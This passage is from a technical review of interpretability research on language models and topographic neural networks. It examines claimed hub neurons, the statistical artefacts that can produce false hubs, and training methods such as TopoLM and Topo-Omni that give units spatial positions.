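The losses are probably relative to the original score, because a model that lost 69.8 percentage points and ended at the guessing level of 25% would have started near 95%. The last column estimates each model's original score by assuming relative losses and a fall to exactly 25%. These estimates are close to what the models normally achieve, so all five were probably guessing after their hubs were removed. If so, the loss grew with model size only because larger models started with higher scores.

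If disabling the hubs reduces a model's accuracy to chance (25%) on every subject, the model has lost something that all the subjects need, but this could be the ability to read the question. Such a complete collapse can't show whether the hubs contribute separately to law, physics and history. A more informative test would disable one or two hubs at a time and score each subject separately while accuracy is still above chance.

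When Zheng and colleagues instead disabled the 10% of coordinates with the lowest degree, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 2.86%. Disabling the lowest 25% reduced it by 11.73%, but the model still scored over 51%, compared with 30% when they used WANDA, an activation-based pruning method, to choose what to remove. Low-degree coordinates therefore seem relatively dispensable, though comparing them with random coordinates would show this more directly.

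The correlations also vary slightly with subject. Zheng and colleagues compared the average pattern of correlations across ten subjects and found that the patterns for every pair of subjects correlated above 0.9. The correlation was above 0.98 among mathematics, physics and engineering, and below 0.95 between these and law. They also found a coordinate that, unlike a hub, affects some subjects more than others. Fixing it at various values changed 3.57 times as many answers to science and engineering questions as to social science questions. However, they found it by sweeping through many coordinates, so the ratio needs checking on questions not used in the search.

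### Whether large activations explain the hubs

Rare spikes can give a coordinate a high degree here, although high variance alone can't, because correlations don't depend on scale. In language models, the largest activations often occur on the first token of a text. Suppose two coordinates are unrelated on 255 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1, but both reach 16 on the first token. Their correlation over the 256 tokens is 0.5. If both reach 100, it is 0.97. Every coordinate with such a spike would be strongly correlated with all the others that have one, whatever the text's subject. This could produce a stable set of hubs with no role in any particular domain.

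Large activations could also explain the damage. A transformer rescales the activation vector before each layer reads it, typically by dividing by the root mean square of its entries. A vector with 99 entries of size 1 and one of size 30 has a root mean square of 3.16. Setting the large entry to zero lowers this to 0.995, so every other entry reaches the next layer about 3.2 times as large as before. Later layers therefore receive distorted input even if the large entry carried no information about the text.

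The best evidence against this explanation is that, in all five models, disabling hubs did more damage than disabling the most active coordinates. If only activation size mattered, disabling the most active coordinates should have done the most damage. But the strength of this evidence depends on how one ranks activity. A ranking by signed averages would miss a coordinate that is usually near −30, and a ranking by typical size could miss one that is small on most tokens and very large on a few. The comparison is also between groups and doesn't match each hub with an equally active non-hub, so the contribution of the links themselves remains unknown.

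### Neurons on several domains' lists

To find shared neurons, Wang and colleagues scored neurons on three kinds of text: answers to mathematics problems, solutions to Python tasks, and Wikipedia articles. In each layer, they listed the top neurons for each kind of text, then divided the number on all three lists by the number on at least one. Their "attention neurons" are coordinates of the attention heads' combined output, each with its own outgoing weights.

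| Share of neurons selected | Attention neurons on all three lists | Neurons in neuron blocks on all three lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.4% | 8.5% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 24.9% | 11.0% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 25.8% | 13.7% | 0.4% |

These percentages understate how much of each domain's list is shared, because the denominator includes every neuron on any of the three lists. At the 1% cutoff, 26.4% means that between 35% and 52% of each domain's selected attention neurons are common to all three domains. For neuron blocks, the range is 12% to 22%. Wang and colleagues selected the same number of neurons from every layer, so a concentration in certain layers can't explain the overlap.

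A neuron can appear on all three lists without doing anything useful for the three domains. Neurons score highly if they make a large and steady contribution to their layer's output, and the score doesn't compare one prompt with another. A neuron that added the same vector on every token would rank near the top for any text. Attribution patching on matched prompts excludes constant contributions like this, which may be one reason the 46-task study found an overlap of only 3.0% between tasks from different domains.

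The same study includes ablations that bear on how much these broadly active neurons matter. In Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues set to zero the five highest-scoring neurons for code in each layer's neuron block. In a separate test, they excluded the neurons that also scored highly on Wikipedia text and set to zero the top 1% of the rest, about 97 per layer. They measured accuracy and perplexity, which here means how badly the model predicts text, not the t-SNE setting of the same name.

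| | No neurons removed | 5 per layer, unfiltered | 97 per layer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in perplexity, Python tasks | – | 264% | 77% |
| Rise in perplexity, mathematics | – | 170% | 24% |
| Rise in perplexity, Wikipedia | – | 741% | 3% |
| Accuracy, Python tasks | 82.3% | 74.3% | 3.2% |
| Accuracy, mathematics | 94.4% | 92.8% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy, general knowledge | 81.4% | 81.8% | 82.4% |

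The unfiltered neurons are clearly hubs when measured by perplexity. Removing five per layer ruined the prediction of all three kinds of text, while removing about 20 times as many filtered neurons barely affected the prediction of Wikipedia text. When measured by accuracy, the unfiltered neurons hardly matter to mathematics or general knowledge, and the model needed the filtered neurons instead to write Python. Whether removing a unit causes broad damage therefore depends on the test as well as on the unit.

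The reason for the discrepancy is unclear. The model may be more robust when it writes its own answer to an instruction than when it has to predict somebody else's text. Another result suggests that the failure is specific to certain formats. Removing the five unfiltered neurons lowered accuracy by only eight points on the first collection of Python problems, but from 83.5% to zero on a second, HumanEval+. A model that had lost its ability to write Python should have failed both. The test was also close to the point of general damage, since Wang and colleagues report that removing ten or more unfiltered neurons per layer severely damaged the model's output in general.

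Wikipedia text was used both as the filter and as one of the tests, so some of the filtered neurons' selectivity is guaranteed. The general-knowledge questions were used only as a test, and the score on them stayed the same, which is better evidence that filtering removes widely used neurons from the list.

### Neurons that serve several languages

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for neurons shared by English, Chinese, Thai, French, German and Swahili. They defined a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix, and counted it as related to a language if removing it changed the model's output by more than a set amount on sampled sentences in that language. They classed neurons related to all six languages as shared and all the others as exclusive, so under their formula a neuron related to five of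 the six is exclusive.

In 20 models with up to 9 billion parameters, the neurons shared by all six languages and those exclusive to a typical language each made up very roughly 0.3% of the total. About half of a language's neurons were therefore shared by all six, whereas six random sets of that size would almost never have a neuron common to all of them. Disabling either the shared or the exclusive neurons raised perplexity sharply, while disabling the same number of random neurons hardly changed it.

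Chen and colleagues report that shared neurons became more numerous and more important in newer models. Within groups of similar models, such as the three generations of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose with scores on multilingual tests, with an average correlation of 0.92. With only three data points, a correlation of 0.92 has a p-value of about 0.26, so the evidence comes from the pattern repeating across groups rather than from any single group.

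They measured importance by the rise in perplexity per neuron removed, and found that in Qwen2.5 models this was often several orders of magnitude larger for shared neurons than for exclusive ones. Perplexity exaggerates these differences. Suppose a model's normal perplexity is 10, and it rises to 1,000 without the exclusive neurons and to 100,000 without an equal number of shared ones. The shared neurons then count as 101 times as important. But perplexity is the exponential of the training loss, and the loss rises by 4.6 in the first case and 9.2 in the second, which is only twice as much. A model that guessed uniformly among 150,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 150,000, so both damaged versions are already badly broken.

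The study's measurements don't establish its claim that the shared neurons of recent models are a basis for abstract thought. A neuron that serves six languages doesn't necessarily serve many domains, since it could respond only to multiplication, in Swahili as well as German. A neuron whose removal changes the output for every sentence in every language might just have large activations. Running the same comparison over domains within each language would separate neurons that work the same way in any language from neurons that everything depends on.

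Chen and colleagues trained only the shared neurons, only the exclusive ones, or an equal number of random ones on ordinary multilingual text, then tested the models on school mathematics problems in five languages. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average score rose by 5.7 points after training shared neurons, 3.6 after exclusive ones and 0.7 after random ones. In the 1-billion-parameter version, training exclusive neurons gave the larger gain (4.2 points against 3.1 for shared ones). Training either kind seems to help more than training random neurons, but training shared neurons doesn't consistently help more than training exclusive ones.

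### The global workspace claim

A concept can be widely used even if no single neuron is a hub, because the network can represent it as a direction in activation space that spans many neurons. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues made a claim about widely used representations of this kind, borrowing the term "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness. In that theory, specialised brain processes share information by broadcasting a small part of it to all the others.

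A transformer's architecture already provides part of a workspace, because each layer adds its output to a vector that all later layers can read. Even a useless direction in that vector is available to every later layer, so availability is weak evidence that a representation works as a workspace. If the model uses a representation as a workspace, changing it should alter the model's answers on many unrelated tasks, in ways that match its content, while changing other directions with as much variance should not have this effect. Counting the later units that respond to the representation is a weaker test, because a direction with large activations will influence many units whatever it represents.

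### False hubs from frequent activity

Correcting for how often each unit is active, as in the study that set aside 17 "always on" neurons, removes most of the links that frequently active units would get by chance. Even after this correction, a weak relation is easier to detect for a frequently active unit.

Among 10,000 blocks of text, a feature active in 100 blocks and another active in 5,000 should share 50 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5. If they share 65, or 30% more than expected, the z-score is 3. If the second feature is also active in only 100 blocks, the expected overlap is 1, and a 30% excess gives a z-score of just 0.3. The two relations are equally strong, but a z-score threshold of 3 would link only the pair with the more frequent feature. Across a whole dictionary, frequent features therefore get more links. Comparing numbers of links only among features of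 similar frequency avoids this.

### False hubs from large communities

A unit's degree can also reflect the size of its community. Power and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence for hubs in human functional brain networks*, identified this problem in brain scans, where the links are correlations between the activity of different places in the brain. Places in a large network correlate with its many other members, so they have a high degree even if they correlate only weakly with the rest of the brain. Power and colleagues recommended looking instead for places where several networks meet.

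Suppose one community has 200 units, each linked to about 100 of the others and to nothing outside. In a second community of 20 units, one unit links to all 19 other members and to five units in each of three other communities, for a total of 34 links. Ranking by degree puts all 200 members of the large community above this unit, even though their participation coefficients are 0 and its coefficient is 0.62.

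Zheng and colleagues identified the hubs in Qwen2.5 from this kind of graph, which they built from correlations, and ranked coordinates by degree. They say they have not yet looked for communities in it. The 50 hubs might connect many groups of coordinates or might all belong to the largest group, and calculating their participation coefficients would show which.

### False hubs from high-dimensional geometry

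If the links join nearest neighbours, high dimensionality alone can produce hubs. The standard measure is a point's $k$-occurrence, the number of other points that have it among their $k$ nearest neighbours. The average is always $k$, because every point has $k$ nearest neighbours. In two or three dimensions, most points have a $k$-occurrence near this average. In hundreds of dimensions, a few points can have a $k$-occurrence in the thousands while many have zero.

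Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, describe how this happens. When points are drawn at random from a normal distribution in 300 dimensions, nearly all distances between pairs are close to 25, and none of the 10,000 distances they sampled was below 20. A point slightly closer to the centre than the rest will therefore be on many nearest-neighbour lists without resembling the points that list it, like the central point that hid the clusters in the t-SNE experiment.

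Cosine similarity doesn't avoid this problem, because it ranks neighbours in the same order as Euclidean distance once all vectors have the same length. A feature whose direction is close to the average of all the features will tend to appear on many nearest-neighbour lists. A researcher who links each SAE feature to its ten nearest neighbours and then finds a "hub concept" may only have found a feature close to that average.

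Some hubs in high-dimensional spaces are not artefacts. Nielsen and colleagues also studied the comparison a language model makes between a text and each token when it picks the next token. The tokens nearest to the text are the most probable ones. They proved that these distances become nearly equal only if the model gives all tokens almost the same probability. Yet they found extreme hubs in all five models they tested. With 50,000 short texts, at least one token was among the ten most probable for more than 10,000 of them.

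These hubs were common tokens such as "the" and the comma. In Pythia, a token's $k$-occurrence had a rank correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in the collection the texts came from, but only 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of books. The model had adjusted its guesses to the kind of text. Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time when it was another token. However, when Nielsen and colleagues compared the models' internal vectors with each other by ordinary distance, they generally found nuisance hubs, and they recommend making such comparisons only with a method that reduces hubness.

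A simple method of this kind keeps a link only if each unit is on the other's list. This removes most geometric hubs, because a central point keeps at most $k$ links even if it is on thousands of lists. But the same limit applies to every unit, so a real hub can't have a high degree either. A better way to find out which hubs are real is to keep the original lists and compare the highest $k$-occurrences with those among random vectors with the same mean and covariance.

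### How to check a suspected hub

These problems suggest a procedure for testing a set of suspected hubs:

1. Choose the hubs on one half of the texts and do all later tests on the other half. The texts should cover several domains, and each domain should use more than one format, so that a unit for option letters doesn't pass as a unit for reasoning.
2. Compare the hub score with a suitable baseline: units of similar frequency and community size for degree, the expected value under random linking for the participation coefficient, and random vectors for neighbour lists.
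3. If the links are correlations, recompute them without the first token of each text, and again using ranks in place of raw activations. Hubs that come from a few spikes will disappear.
4. For each hub, find non-hubs in the same layer that match it in activation size and in how often they are active. Draw several such sets to see how much the results vary.
5. Ablate the hubs and the matched non-hubs in the same way, starting with very few units, and measure the loss in every domain separately.

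The right measure of activation size depends on the ablation. If the ablation sets units to zero, the matched units should have the same mean squared activation. If it replaces each unit's activation with its average, they should have the same variance.

Some hubs may have no matching non-hub with activations of similar size. If three coordinates in a layer have activations hundreds of times larger than the rest and all three are hubs, this kind of experiment cannot separate the effect of their links from the effect of their activation size. A researcher should then report these coordinates separately and test the remaining hubs.

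The invented results below show why the matched control matters. The numbers are losses of accuracy in percentage points.

| Units ablated | Mathematics | Code | Grammar | Social reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 22 | 20 | 18 | 21 |
| Random units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matched non-hubs | 20 | 19 | 17 | 19 |

The hubs seem essential to the whole model when compared with random units, but removing them lowers scores by only one or two points more in each domain than removing equally large and equally active non-hubs. If removing these matched units had lowered scores by only 3 points, most of the damage from removing the hubs would be due to something that distinguishes them from other active units, and their position in the graph would be a good candidate.

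## Networks trained to place similar units side by side

Some researchers give each unit of a network a position on a grid and train the network so that neighbouring units respond similarly. Position is meaningful by design in these topographic networks, so they are a useful comparison for claims about regions in ordinary models.

### Self-organising maps

The idea goes back to the self-organising map, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982. Each unit on a grid has a weight vector as long as the input. For every input $x$, the algorithm finds the unit whose weights match it best, then moves the weights of that unit and its grid neighbours towards the input:

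$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\, h_j\,(x - w_j)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size, and $h_j$ is largest for the best-matching unit and falls with distance from it on the grid. Suppose five units in a row have weights of 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, and the input is 0.9. The second unit matches exactly. If its two neighbours move a quarter of the way to the input, their weights become 0.3 and 0.45, while the last two weights stay the same. After many inputs, the weights tend to vary gradually along the row.

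In *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*, Truong and Hasson (2025) point out that researchers now use such maps to lay out the features of already trained networks. This only arranges existing features on a surface, whereas topographic training changes the network itself.

### How TopoLM learns a layout

TopoLM is a version of GPT-2 small that Rathi and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. It has 12 layers, each with an attention block and a neuron block. Each block's outputs have fixed positions on their own 28-by-28 grid, in a random order that differs between blocks. If the order were the same in every block, the model could satisfy the spatial objective by passing one pattern from layer to layer.

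At each training step, Rathi and colleagues pick five random neighbourhoods on every grid, each reaching up to five units in every direction from its centre. For each pair of units in a neighbourhood, they compute the correlation between the two units' activations and the inverse of the distance between them. The smoothness loss compares the list of correlations, $r$, with the list of inverse distances, $d$:

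$$\text{SL} = \tfrac12\left(1 - \text{corr}(r, d)\right)$$

The loss is 0 if the two lists match perfectly and 1 if they are exactly opposed. As an invented example, take units A, B and C, and three places at 0, 1 and 3 along a row:

| Pair | Correlation of activations | Inverse distance, order A, B, C | Inverse distance, order A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
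| A and C | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1 |

In the order A, B, C, the correlation between the lists is 0.999 and the loss is 0.0004. In the order A, C, B, the correlation is −0.87 and the loss is 0.93. Training can't swap B and C because their positions are fixed, so it has to change the network's weights until neighbouring units respond alike.

The loss would be the same if the three correlations were 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01, because multiplying a list by a positive constant doesn't change its correlation with another list. A low loss therefore means that similarity falls with distance, but neighbours may still be only weakly similar.

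The full training objective adds the next-token loss to 2.5 times the sum of the smoothness losses. If activations are unrelated to position at the start, each of the 24 grids has a loss of about 0.5, so the spatial term is about 30. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a next-token loss of about 11. By the end of training, the spatial term was 0.27 and the next-token loss was 3.08. Rathi and colleagues chose 2.5 after an extensive search, because lower weights produced too little spatial order and higher ones harmed performance.

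### TopoLM's clusters and their match with brain data

Rathi and colleagues tested TopoLM's layout with the language localizer, which contrasts sentences with non-words. They found several separate clusters of language-selective units, and most clusters responded to other word lists in similar ways, as the brain's language areas do. However, unlike human language areas, TopoLM's units did not respond more to sentences than to scrambled words, and neither did those of a control model trained without the smoothness loss.

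They also compared responses to verbs and nouns, which activate different patches of the human cortex. They measured clustering with Moran's I, which compares each unit's value with its neighbours' values. The score is near 1 for a smooth map, near 0 for a random one and negative for a chequerboard. Because each point in a brain scan averages over many neurons, they also computed the score after blending each unit's activity with that of its neighbours.

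| | Moran's I, single units | Moran's I, after blending |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Control model | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Human brain scans | – | 0.96 |

Blending makes any map smoother. It raised the control's score to 0.60, higher than TopoLM's score without blending, so much of TopoLM's apparent closeness to the brain comes from blending. Training accounts for the difference between the two models, which is 0.37 for single units and 0.21 after blending.

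A third test is more informative because the smoothness loss doesn't directly favour either outcome. In an earlier brain study, concrete nouns and verbs activated different areas, but abstract ones did not. TopoLM's map had a similar pattern, with a Moran's I of 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones, compared with 0.11 and 0.12 for the control.

TopoLM's next-token loss was 3.075 (a perplexity of 21.6), compared with 2.966 (19.4) for the control. It scored 5 points lower on the grammar benchmark BLiMP (71% against 76%), but its average on GLUE, a broader language test, was 3 points higher. The spatial layout didn't improve predictions of human brain activity, where TopoLM scored 0.78 and the control 0.80. Those predictions come from a regression on the model's activations that ignores where the units are.

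Rathi and colleagues conclude that a single spatial objective drives the organisation of the human language system. Their results show that such an objective can produce several of the patterns found in that system, but they don't show that it causes those patterns in people.

### Local connections in Topoformer

*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) produces a spatial layout without a smoothness loss, using two changes that restrict which units interact inside an attention head.

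The first, spatial querying, changes how a head scores the relevance of one token to another. An ordinary head multiplies each query entry by the matching key entry and adds the results. Topoformer instead multiplies each key entry by the sum of the query entries near it on the grid. Suppose the query is (1, 2, 0), the key is (1, 0, 3), and each sum covers an entry and its immediate neighbours in the row. The ordinary score is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. The summed query is (3, 3, 2), so the new score is 3 + 0 + 6 = 9. The key's large third entry now counts towards the score because the sum it is multiplied by includes the neighbouring second entry of the query.

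The second change, spatial reweighting, applies to the matrix that processes the head's output. Each output unit receives input only from nearby units, through connections that start out large and positive. Neighbouring output units therefore share most of their inputs, which makes their activations similar from the beginning.

In a one-layer model trained to classify film reviews, spatial querying organised the queries and keys but not the values or the head's output. Adding spatial reweighting organised those too. Accuracy was 83% for an ordinary model, 81% with spatial querying and 75% with both.

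Binhuraib and colleagues then trained a 16-layer Topoformer version of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Topoformer has only one attention head per layer, because multiple heads would have no spatial order. On GLUE, the standard model with several heads scored 78.1, an ordinary model with one head scored 76.9, and Topoformer scored 75.3. Having a single head therefore accounts for 1.2 points of the 2.8-point gap, and the local connections account for the other 1.6.

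Topoformer's maps differed clearly between sentences about animate and inanimate things, and between concrete and abstract ones. They differed much less between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in closely matched pairs.

Rathi and colleagues ran their verb and noun tests on Topoformer and found that smooth maps can be misleading. With the words from the concreteness study, Moran's I was about 0.60 for both concrete and abstract words, although no unit reliably distinguished verbs from nouns. If neighbouring units have correlated activations, even random differences between two sets of words will be similar across neighbours and form smooth patches. A clustering score from a topographic network therefore means little until the units pass a test of selectivity. Rathi and colleagues suggest that Topoformer's units did not separate verbs from nouns partly because only its attention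 layers are topographic, and attention mainly handles relations between words, whereas these tests use one or two words at a time.

### Topo-Omni

TopoLM has 24 separate grids, so a cluster can't extend from one layer to the next. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) describes Topo-Omni, a model that handles images, sound and text and has all its layers on a single sheet. The model has separate modules for vision and hearing, and a language module that combines their outputs.

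An existing model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, was fine-tuned on 4,364 videos using an objective with two parts. The first is a spatial loss with the same form as TopoLM's, with nearness defined as 1/(1 + distance). The second trains the model to reproduce the original model's descriptions of the videos.

After each layer, a matrix $W$ converts the activation vector into positions on the sheet, and its inverse converts them back before the next layer. If nothing alters the sheet in between, the two steps cancel out. Training can therefore make the sheet smoother by changing $W$ without changing what the model computes. This makes it less surprising that the layout did not measurably reduce performance. On OmniBench, a test that combines images, sound and text, Topo-Omni scored 43.8%, compared with 43.7% for a counterpart fine-tuned without the spatial loss and 43.4% for the original model.

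Topo-Omni developed clusters for faces, scenes, objects, written words, speech and voices. Across ten kinds of stimulus, its face cluster's responses correlated at 0.88 with those of the human fusiform face area. But its non-topographic counterpart matched the human response profiles about equally well, so the spatial loss wasn't responsible for the match.

The counterpart also had selective units in similar numbers and with similar strength, but they were scattered over the sheet in a "salt-and-pepper" pattern, while Topo-Omni's formed large patches. Clustering was higher in Topo-Omni on every localizer. This is the clearest evidence that units can specialise without any spatial order, because both models started from the same network and learned from the same videos.

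The difference in clustering was much smaller for the three higher-cognitive localizers, which cover language, demanding mental tasks and reasoning about other people's beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to training the sheet on videos with sound but running these localizers on written text. Two units that respond alike to videos may respond differently to written sentences, and the spatial loss never penalised that difference.

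Weak selectivity is another possible explanation for the result for beliefs, where the difference in average responses was only 0.15 standard deviations and no unit passed the significance threshold used for the other localizers. It doesn't fit the language result, because the language units' average responses to sentences and to non-words differed by 1.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the face units' preference. Playing the same sentences as speech would test the mismatch explanation directly.

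AlKhamissi and colleagues also altered the activity of face units in the vision module. When they pushed the activations of the most selective 10% away from their usual response to faces, the model could hardly identify faces but still recognised bodies, scenes and objects. Doing the same to units selective for another category left face identification almost intact. When they pushed 15% of the face-selective units towards the face response, the model identified nearly every stimulus as a face.

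These units matter for recognising faces. But the researchers chose them by their responses, and they acknowledge that the same kind of intervention is possible in a network without a layout. The experiment therefore doesn't show that being close together makes the units more important.

### Causal effects and small samples

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, compared causal effects in image classifiers with and without topographic training. They used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and added a penalty on differences between the weights of neighbouring units:

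$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}} = \alpha \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{adjacent}} \lVert w_i - w_j\rVert^2$$

The study trained three networks from different random seeds for each of three values of $\alpha$. For each of 20 image classes, it took the 16 units that the class activated most and patched their activations into the network while the network processed an image of another class. It then divided the resulting change in output by the change from patching 16 random units.

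| | No penalty | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the most active units, relative to random units | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Average grid distance between the most active units | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

The selected units that Ranka and colleagues call topographic clusters are hardly clustered. With the strongest penalty, the average distance between them is 9.95, which is 6.1% less than in the networks without the penalty. On this 16-by-24 grid, random sets of 16 units average 10.62, while a compact four-by-four block would average 2.1.

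The higher ratio may also have a simpler explanation. The random units aren't matched for activation size, so the ratio will rise if the penalty widens the gap between the most active units and typical ones, wherever the units are. Comparing a compact patch with a scattered set of equally active units in the same network would be a better test of position.

The strength of the statistical evidence depends on what counts as an independent observation. The difference between the strongest penalty and no penalty has a p-value of 0.082 if each of the three seeds is one observation, and below 0.0001 if each of the 60 combinations of class and seed is one. A t-test divides the average difference by $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of observations. If $s$ stays the same, going from 3 observations to 60 makes the t-statistic about 4.5 times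 as large. The t-statistic needed for p < 0.05 also falls from 4.30 to 2.00.

But the 60 observations come from only three trained networks per setting, and results for 20 classes in one network share whatever is unusual about it. The effective number of independent observations is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of classes per network and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same network. If $\rho$ were 0.2, the 60 results would be worth about 12. If it were 1, they would be worth three. Testing more classes shows whether the effect holds throughout these networks, but only training more networks can show whether it would happen again.

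The effect is probably real, since the three networks with the strongest penalty had average ratios of 2.53, 2.89 and 2.97, all well above the 1.68 average without the penalty. The size of the effect is much less certain. In a smaller, four-layer network, the ratio never exceeded 1.42.

Topographic training did not make individual neurons more likely to have a single meaning. On a scale where 0 means a neuron responds equally to all classes and 1 means it responds to only one, the average was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with the strongest penalty. Ranka and colleagues also report that a sparse autoencoder used 11% fewer features per image patch after topographic training, but they warn that this could reflect the loss of accuracy. The counts are also hard to interpret because they exceed 1,100 active features per patch, although the autoencoder is described as keeping only 32.

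### Similar weights and similar activations

Truong and Hasson trained small image classifiers with a layer of 121 units on an 11-by-11 grid. They compared two ways to make immediate neighbours alike, penalising differences in either their incoming weights or their activations. They trained ten networks at each of six penalty strengths, along with ten ordinary ones.

Only the weight penalty produced smooth maps. The activation penalty gave negative values of Moran's I, meaning that high and low activity tended to alternate across the grid. Networks could satisfy this penalty by making some pairs of units almost identical and leaving the rest uncorrelated. With the strongest activation penalty, 21% of all pairs in networks trained on handwritten digits had a correlation near 1, compared with 12% under the weight penalty. Rewarding similar neighbours does not always create regions.

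Networks trained with the weight penalty were also more robust to noise. When Truong and Hasson added random noise to the weights from the grid to the output, accuracy on digits fell by 5–10% under the weight penalty and by 10–20% under the activation penalty. Ordinary networks also lost more accuracy than those with the weight penalty. On noisy images of digits, the weight penalty fairly consistently outperformed the activation penalty, but on photographs it helped only at high noise levels. Moderate penalties lowered accuracy on clean images by up to 3%.

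Truong and Hasson used immediate neighbours because they object to losses that match similarity to distance over a whole grid. Such a loss also penalises similar units that are far apart, so finding clusters afterwards only confirms that training worked. TopoLM's loss applies only within small neighbourhoods, so the objection applies less to its larger patterns, but its training still rewards smoothness over a few units. The more interesting results concern what the loss does not specify, such as which distinctions form clusters and how many clusters form.

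### Positions that change what the network computes

In all these networks except Topoformer, position affects training but not the finished network's calculations. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (Mészáros, Knight and colleagues, 2025) describes trained networks in which moving a neuron does change the result.

Their networks classify recordings of spoken digits. The neurons communicate by brief pulses called spikes, and the time a spike takes to arrive equals the distance between the two neurons:

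$$d_{ji} = \sqrt{(x_i - x_j)^2 + (y_i - y_j)^2}$$

The delay between two neurons equals the distance between them, so a spike from a neuron at (0, 0) takes 5 time units to reach one at (3, 4). Moving the second neuron to (6, 8) doubles that delay and changes the delays between that neuron and most of the others. Gradient descent adjusts the positions along with the weights. For 128 neurons in two dimensions, the network learns 256 coordinates instead of 16,384 separate delays. Accuracy was similar to that of networks that learned each delay freely.

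Once the network was trained, Mészáros and colleagues could accurately predict a neuron's position from its input weights. Inputs for similar sound frequencies connected most strongly to neurons in similar parts of the layout. No term in the objective rewarded neighbours for responding alike, so this is better evidence than TopoLM's clusters that spatial order can arise because it is useful for a task.

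The connections became more modular as the researchers increased a penalty on strong, long-distance connections. Even without the penalty, removing the longest connections did less damage than in networks with freely learned delays. But Mészáros and colleagues say the functional roles of groups of nearby neurons "remain unclear" in this simple task. Their results link position to input and wiring, but don't yet show regions for different abilities.

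### What topographic networks imply about ordinary ones

Topographic networks can perform well with a spatial layout, at least up to about 3 billion parameters. The comparison between Topo-Omni and its counterpart also shows that finding units selective for faces or language in an ordinary model is no evidence that those units form a region.

TopoLM has a verb cluster because training made units that are close together on a grid respond similarly. Networks trained this way therefore can't reveal a hidden spatial organisation in an ordinary model. The TopoLM cluster doesn't imply, for example, that the verb units in GPT-2 have strong connections to each other or point in similar directions.

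If mathematics and code ended up side by side in all ten copies of TopoLM trained with different random seeds, that would be good evidence that the two tend to activate similar units. But a researcher could measure that similarity directly by correlating activations in an ordinary model, without giving any unit a position.
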